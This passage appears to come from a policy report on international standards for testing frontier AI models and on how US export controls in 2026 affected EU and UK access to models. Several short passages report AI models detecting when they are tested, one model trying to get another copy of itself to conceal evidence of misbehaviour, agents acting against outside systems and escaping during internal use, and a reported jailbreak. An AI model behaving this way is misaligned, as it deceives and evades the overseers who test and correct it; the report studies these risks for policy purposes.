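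Its scope is narrow. It covers automated tests that use existing questions and need no direct human judgement, as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. It leaves out:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents;
- tests of how a model tends to behave;
- "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not do alone.

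Evaluators rely heavily on these methods to examine the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The question-and-answer tests that governments have agreed on first are therefore the least informative about the gravest dangers. Starting with them makes sense for scientists, who understand them best, but it leaves regulators without common methods for the dangers that matter most. The network plans to work on agents next.

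Members also disagree about how to report results. They accept that evaluators should explain their methods and state how uncertain their results are, and that templates would help. But they have not settled how flexible a template should be, or how much evaluators can reveal without helping someone misuse a model. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related questions and successful jailbreaks.

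The UK has the most prominent role in this work. AISI coordinates the network in 2026, led the hacking tests and supplied much of the software and statistics. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of only three members to run those tests. It also helped analyse the transcripts. Unlike AISI, the AI Office supervises developers under a binding law. If it started to expect the network's methods in the reports it receives under the Code, those methods would gain legal weight far sooner than through a formal standard.

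### The formal route through standards bodies

EU law allows developers to rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it. The Commission must first request one from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI would draft the text, and national standards bodies would comment and vote on it. The Commission would then check it against the Act. Developers who follow the standard would be presumed to comply only once the Commission had published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

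The committee's main programme does not yet help with frontier models. It responds to a May 2023 request for standards on high-risk AI systems and covers subjects like risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The programme's first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, 29 months after the request. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 for standards on frontier models would produce a first public draft in mid-2029.

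The ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify companies under it. The certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that a particular model is safe to release. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing and is planned to include a part on red-teaming, which is more relevant to frontier models.

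International standards could reach further than European ones. CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC texts, and the three American state laws already refer to international standards, so a good ISO standard on testing agents could affect developers' work in both Europe and the United States. American and Chinese experts sit on the ISO and IEC committees alongside European ones, so the EU could not expect an ISO standard to simply reproduce its Code.

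Any such standard would have to be fairly general, because standards bodies take years to agree on a text and often leave it unchanged for several more. A list of specific tasks would go out of date in that time, but rules for choosing tasks, recording attempts and handling cheating might still apply.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI and to a questionnaire about how they apply it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers.

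In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers welcomed a revised version and reported that many more companies were taking part. The US is a member of the G7, so this is one of the few international arrangements on AI risk that it supports.

A common questionnaire makes companies' answers easier to find, but it does not make their tests comparable. Two developers could both truthfully write that outside experts had tested their models, even if one gave the experts two days with a chatbot and the other gave them six weeks with the safeguards off. The ministers seem to have recognised this problem, as they planned talks with the OECD and members of the testing network on making risk assessments more comparable.

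### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Two political declarations followed the summer's incidents with AI agents. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations (UN) on 21 September 2026. Leaders or ministers from 21 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

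They asked developers to test models before release and give independent experts enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability levels. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

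*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call a day after its publication. The Call is not binding and does not specify the capability levels at which governments should act (Hindustan Times, 2026). The missing levels matter because, unlike nuclear inspectors, who can weigh enriched uranium, governments have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to a dangerous threshold.

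Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected instead that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the US could make them behave now by enforcing existing laws. But enforcement is connected to common test methods, because the Commission would need test results that stand up in court.

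The second declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, came out of a meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Companies signed this one too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

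It is unclear whether the UK signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of governments and leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Those three governments took part in the meeting, so the Dutch may have confused participants with signatories. Or the three may have signed late, since the Canadian page said the list was still changing. But news reports on the evening after the Dutch page appeared still counted six governments.

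Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and red-teaming methods. If they do, outsiders could for the first time compare evaluations by different institutes and companies on a meaningful scale. Under the text, the testing network has a role in making results comparable.

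The developers' promises are more cautious. They promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice. They also promised to have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which the EU's rules mostly do not cover.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. A standard format for test results would be much less useful without results for Google's models.

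The EU was also less visible in Paris than in September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the UN and the OECD among the participants but no EU official, even though the EU has the most detailed rules on evaluating frontier models.

### Plans for a wider agreement

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board cannot make law. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards, and reviews whether members apply them.

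A board for AI could work in a similar way. For example, it could agree on the minimum information an evaluation report should include and publish a list of members whose developers do not provide it. This peer pressure worked reasonably well among bank regulators, who already had legal powers at home. Few governments have comparable powers over frontier developers, so many of the AI board's members would have little to coordinate at first.

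The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G7 is the easiest of these to convene but leaves out China and India, and the US will chair it in 2027. The UN includes everyone, so agreeing on technical details there is slow.

The G20 is a sensible place for the agreement Andy Burnham wants to reach during Britain's presidency, because it includes most of the powers missing from the autumn's declarations. He has offered AISI's expertise and wants to advance international standards, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed at the time of the Paris meeting that countries could supervise models in different ways. An agreement on how to test and report would fit that view better than one on which models to allow, since each country could still draw its own conclusions.

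### Are the tests good enough to standardise?

Tests quickly become too easy for new models, as AISI found with its hacking ranges. METR has a similar problem, because 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its own tasks.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass any fixed standard and still cause harm afterwards.

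This makes it risky to set a limit on observed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. A rule that barred models with a high rate of detected cheating could encourage developers to train models in ways that hide the cheating without stopping it. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, and a badly designed pass mark would put developers who show the same restraint at a disadvantage.

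Testing itself also became dangerous in 2026, when agents under evaluation acted against outside systems and people. If a standard required every evaluator to run the most demanding tests, some would lack the skill to contain them.

### Why methods should come before pass marks

These weaknesses are a good reason to delay common pass marks, but not common methods. If a treaty required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under either of the other two. Whoever wrote the scoring rule would then decide whether the model needed the safeguards, even if negotiators thought they had settled that by agreeing on a limit.

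A common reporting format would be useful even while experts disagree about scoring. Evaluators could state the model version, prompt, tools, token limit and number of attempts, and explain how they treated cheating and faulty tasks. They could also keep the transcripts so that another institute could rescore them under a different rule. METR did part of this by publishing all three estimates, so a reader who disagrees with its usual rule can see how much difference the rule makes.

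Developers might welcome a shared format for reporting evaluations because they could send one evaluation to several governments. The EU and the UK could also agree on the format without settling whether testing should be compulsory. The AI Office could require developers to submit results in this format, and AISI could use it to publish its own.

The risk is that governments stop at better reporting. A company could complete an excellent report and still release a model that most experts considered too dangerous. Better reports would make that easier to see, but somebody would still need the power to act on them. Waiting for perfect measurements would also be a mistake, since officials may have to restrict a model based on several imperfect tests that all indicate danger.

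Rules on containing dangerous tests need not wait, because an inspector can check compliance without knowing how capable the model is. The inspector only has to check whether the test network is connected to the internet, whether someone is watching the agents and whether the agents can be stopped. After the incidents of 2026, governments and developers would also find it hard to argue that such rules are unnecessary.

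## What happens to EU and UK influence when the United States restricts access to models?

Common test methods are little use to evaluators who cannot access the model. British and European officials both had this problem in 2026, because the most capable models belonged to American companies and the US government had started to decide who could use them. The US government can weaken the EU's influence by keeping a model off the European market, and the UK's by withholding it from AISI.

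### What the Brussels effect takes for granted

In Bradford's theory, a company accepts European rules because it wants European customers. This assumes that the company wants to sell its best product in Europe and that its own government allows it to. Both assumptions are usually true for cars and chemicals but less certain for frontier models.

In a staged release, a developer first gives a new model to a few chosen customers. It is already giving up most of its sales at that point, so the threat of losing European sales has little effect. Under US export limits, the developer may want to sell in Europe but need the US government's permission, and a European fine on the developer cannot change the government's decision.

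A developer can also benefit from its best model without selling it, for example by using it internally to write code or design the next model. The AI Act mostly does not cover such use.

### April and May: the UK tests while the EU negotiates

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other organisations it did not name. AISI published its test results within a week of the announcement. European officials knew much less. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. The talks gave the agency some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it.

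Politico got no answer when it asked whether the EU's AI Office had access. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier indicated that it did not, saying the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but was not at a stage where it could speculate about access. Meanwhile, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative.

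Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for Mythos. The Commission had not decided which EU body would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how the Commission would keep it secure. A developer could reasonably hesitate to hand over a powerful hacking tool without that information.

### June: a ban on foreign users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It is a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Mythos 5 itself was available only to vetted partners.

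On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company switched the models off for every customer within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports these facts, and the government later confirmed its review of the models, so they are well established.

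The reason for the ban is disputed. According to Just Security, the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reports another explanation, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

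Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from the ban. AISI, the US government and private testers had worked with the company and spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Good results in AISI's tests therefore do not guarantee that a developer will avoid such an order.

The ban also worked against Europe through the mechanism behind the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere because it is hard to treat markets differently. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an American rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. The harm to the US may be why the ban was short. A model that goes only to a list of named organisations is much easier to withhold from foreigners.

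The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Ten days before the ban, Donald Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system. But for more than two weeks, American officials effectively decided whether Europeans could use Fable 5.

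### September and October: AISI loses its place in the queue

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted the delay since Anthropic released the model to selected partners. ENISA helps Europe defend its computer systems but does not supervise AI developers. Its access came from negotiation, and Regnier did not present the testing as an evaluation under the AI Act.

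Anthropic also announced a newer model, Mythos 5.1, that month and said it was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI acknowledged in a published letter that it did not have Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US did.

The evidence for the wider restriction on AISI is weaker. On 24 September Politico, citing an unnamed senior official, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies declined to comment and that the White House did not reply.

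The American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so either the US had tested that model first or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on 11 October, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had changed its mind. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's later test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that the restriction had ended, because the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

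British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. The report of a 17-day interruption is well sourced, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Narayan did admit, though, that a country relying on "someone else's technology" must be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

### How far American export law reaches

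The Commerce Department probably based the June order on its export regulations, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota. The regulations cover information as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US, they treat that as an export to the person's home country. The department can also require a licence immediately by writing to a company, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

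These rules fit model weights best, but most customers never receive the weights and only send requests to Anthropic's servers. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use software this way. Rozenshtein thinks some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the order named the two models, not particular answers, and that a dangerous answer the model has not yet given is not an export.

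In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law was enough. The June dispute did not settle that question, because Anthropic complied and the government soon lifted the order.

Europeans also cannot predict which model Washington will restrict next. Hoefer describes two rules officials could use. They could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. If five models could all find the same kind of software flaw, the first rule would probably leave all five on sale, while the second could block them all. The second rule is easier to apply because officials do not have to know what every other model can do. Hoefer mainly objects that no published standard explains which test results lead to which restrictions.

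### Legal powers compared with voluntary access

Once a developer has placed a model on the EU market, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and fine a developer that refuses. But Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the Act gave the EU no power over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it on the market. The Commission could still try to show that Anthropic's internal use of the model was essential to a service it sold in Europe, but it would need information it lacked about how Anthropic used the model.

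The Commission may soon test how far its powers extend to AI companies' internal research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' answers to its questions. The sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. If that argument succeeded, the EU could use a company's European sales of existing models to influence how the company handles unreleased ones.

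An American ban could still make the EU's powers ineffective. If the United States barred foreigners from accessing a model already on sale in Europe, EU law would require the developer to give the AI Office access that the developer's own government prohibited. The developer would probably withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission's harshest penalty is removing a model from the market, so it would have little leverage over a developer that had already withdrawn.

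AISI got Mythos Preview early because it had something to offer Anthropic. The Decoder attributes its position to £100 million in public funding, its large technical staff and its relationships with developers. It had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by April it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models that were not yet public. The AI Office had struggled to recruit because its pay was rigid and hiring took months. The Decoder doubts that heavy regulation kept Anthropic away, because the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

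After the White House objected, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both EU regulators and the UK's AISI, despite AISI's expertise in testing models.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US federal testing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | AI Act | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers |
| Can a developer refuse? | Not without risking a fine, if the model is on the EU market | Yes | Yes, though the government has other ways to apply pressure |
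| Access to a model that stays in the US | Mostly only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees and Washington does not object | Only if the developer agrees |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | None | None of its own, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Publication of results | No model evaluation announced by early December 2026 | Often, sometimes after release | Stopped in 2026 |

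### The American testing centre

The US has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Under agreements with the large developers, it tests models before release, sometimes with the models' safeguards removed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI works much like AISI but has far less money.

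In April the government hired a director for the US centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two unnamed former officials who say that its staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that the closer connection will bring it more money.

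Trump's order of 2 June gives other American agencies a large part in the testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and Tom's Hardware reports that the decision depends on a classified benchmark. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order encourages but does not require developers to take part (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

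The White House accord of September 2026 relies on developers to supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, met officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire external auditors, and to announce by 31 December how they would monitor their models, partly to stop the models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for these controls. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by then, CNA reported. Officials have not explained how they will check any of this.

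### Is American testing replacing European norms?

American testing is not replacing European methods so far, and it resembles them in several respects. CAISI and AISI both test models before release with the safeguards off, and the EU's Code also expects evaluators to have a version with few safeguards. The accord's auditors and board committees look like the independent checks and internal oversight that the Code requires. These similarities don't prove that Americans copied the EU, because companies have long had auditors and board committees.

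The secrecy of American tests is a more important difference. An institute in Tokyo or São Paulo can download AISI's Inspect software and read the EU's Code, but it cannot copy a classified benchmark or check a result that CAISI does not share. If the most thorough American tests stay secret, European methods may remain easier for other countries to adopt, even if they have less influence on when a model is released.

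American testing could more easily displace European testing by taking up the time before a launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before its planned release. If the US government tests it for 30 days and nobody else may start until that testing ends, AISI has 15 days left, or about 11 working days, little more than half the Code's guideline of 20. AISI would have to rush, or the developer would have to postpone the launch. If AISI and the US government tested at the same time, both could finish about two weeks before the launch.

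The United States has a reasonable argument for getting access first. The official who spoke to Politico said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared a model with partners, and a model that can find unknown flaws in software does give its first users an advantage. But that advantage comes from using the model to attack or defend computers, so it is a weaker reason to exclude a small team of British government testers, who could warn the developer about weaknesses the Americans had missed.

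### EU evaluators inside the laboratories

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such a team could see unreleased models and learn how the company uses them, which would help with the biggest gap in the AI Act. The idea is no longer far-fetched, since Anthropic promised in September to host evaluators from outside organisations.

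The proposal is vulnerable to the same export controls that caused the problem. The June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using its models, so EU inspectors in San Francisco would presumably have lost access at the same time. Evaluators who work in a company's laboratory at its invitation also need its continued permission to stay.

Martino Lena adds that even with access, officials would not know which judgements lie behind a test result. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report that its model is less capable. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to require them to explain each choice. This would not give officials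 access to an unreleased model, but they could compare the reports they receive without sending anyone to California.

### Sharing access among allies

The June ban prompted G7 leaders, meeting in Évian from 15 to 17 June, to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The partners could be governments or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Ursula von der Leyen argued that the EU and the United States would both benefit if the EU used the best models, partly because their financial systems are connected. An attack on a European bank that hadn't fixed flaws in its software could also harm American banks.

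Reuters described the scheme as a way to help partners strengthen their cyber defences, not to let them evaluate models. Evaluators often need to switch off a model's safeguards or examine its reasoning, which a bank using the model to look for flaws in its own software doesn't need to do. The US government would also decide who was trustworthy and could remove a partner in a later dispute.

The EU and UK could do more by pooling their testing. AISI could ask developers for permission to share its results with the AI Office, and the two could plan tests together so that developers had to support only one set of tests. Together they would offer British expertise and the EU market, which might make it harder for Washington to exclude them both. But AISI has often had better access on its own, and British ministers might not want to risk that for the sake of the EU. Developers might also tell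 AISI less if they expected a regulator to read it.

### Building frontier models in Europe

Some European politicians want to depend less on American models. The Commission plans AI "gigafactories" and other large computing centres, and has proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies. After the June shutdown, Narayan raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips.

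A European frontier developer would soften the effect of another American ban, since hospitals and companies could switch to its model. AISI and the AI Office would also have at least one advanced model that Washington could not withhold by restricting access to an American service. But critics say Europe is years behind, and the developer might still need American chips. Officials also could not use a strong European model to find out what an unreleased American one could do.

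### No testing, no sale

The EU could instead bar developers from selling a frontier model in Europe until independent evaluators have tested it and the AI Office has approved it. This would guarantee evaluators access before the launch. It would also make Washington's policy of going first more expensive for American companies, because they could not start selling a model in Europe while the US kept European testers waiting.

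Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported something similar for the US. In an essay published shortly before the June order, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to create a proper process if Washington is going to block and restore access to models. A published American standard would help Europe too, because developers could predict which models they would be free to sell in Europe.

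A testing requirement would not apply to a model that its developer never intends to sell in Europe. It could also lead a developer to keep a specialised model out of Europe if the market there was too small to justify waiting for the tests. To avoid causing delays, the AI Office would need many more evaluators or would have to accept results from AISI and other institutes.

The EU could go further and require developers to have their most capable internal model tested before they can sell any frontier model in the EU. A company that wanted to sell an ordinary chatbot in Germany would then have to let approved evaluators examine the stronger model it kept in California. This would probably require a change to the AI Act, and the US government would almost certainly object. It might also work only if some of the approved evaluators were American, so that a developer could comply without giving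 a foreigner access to the model.
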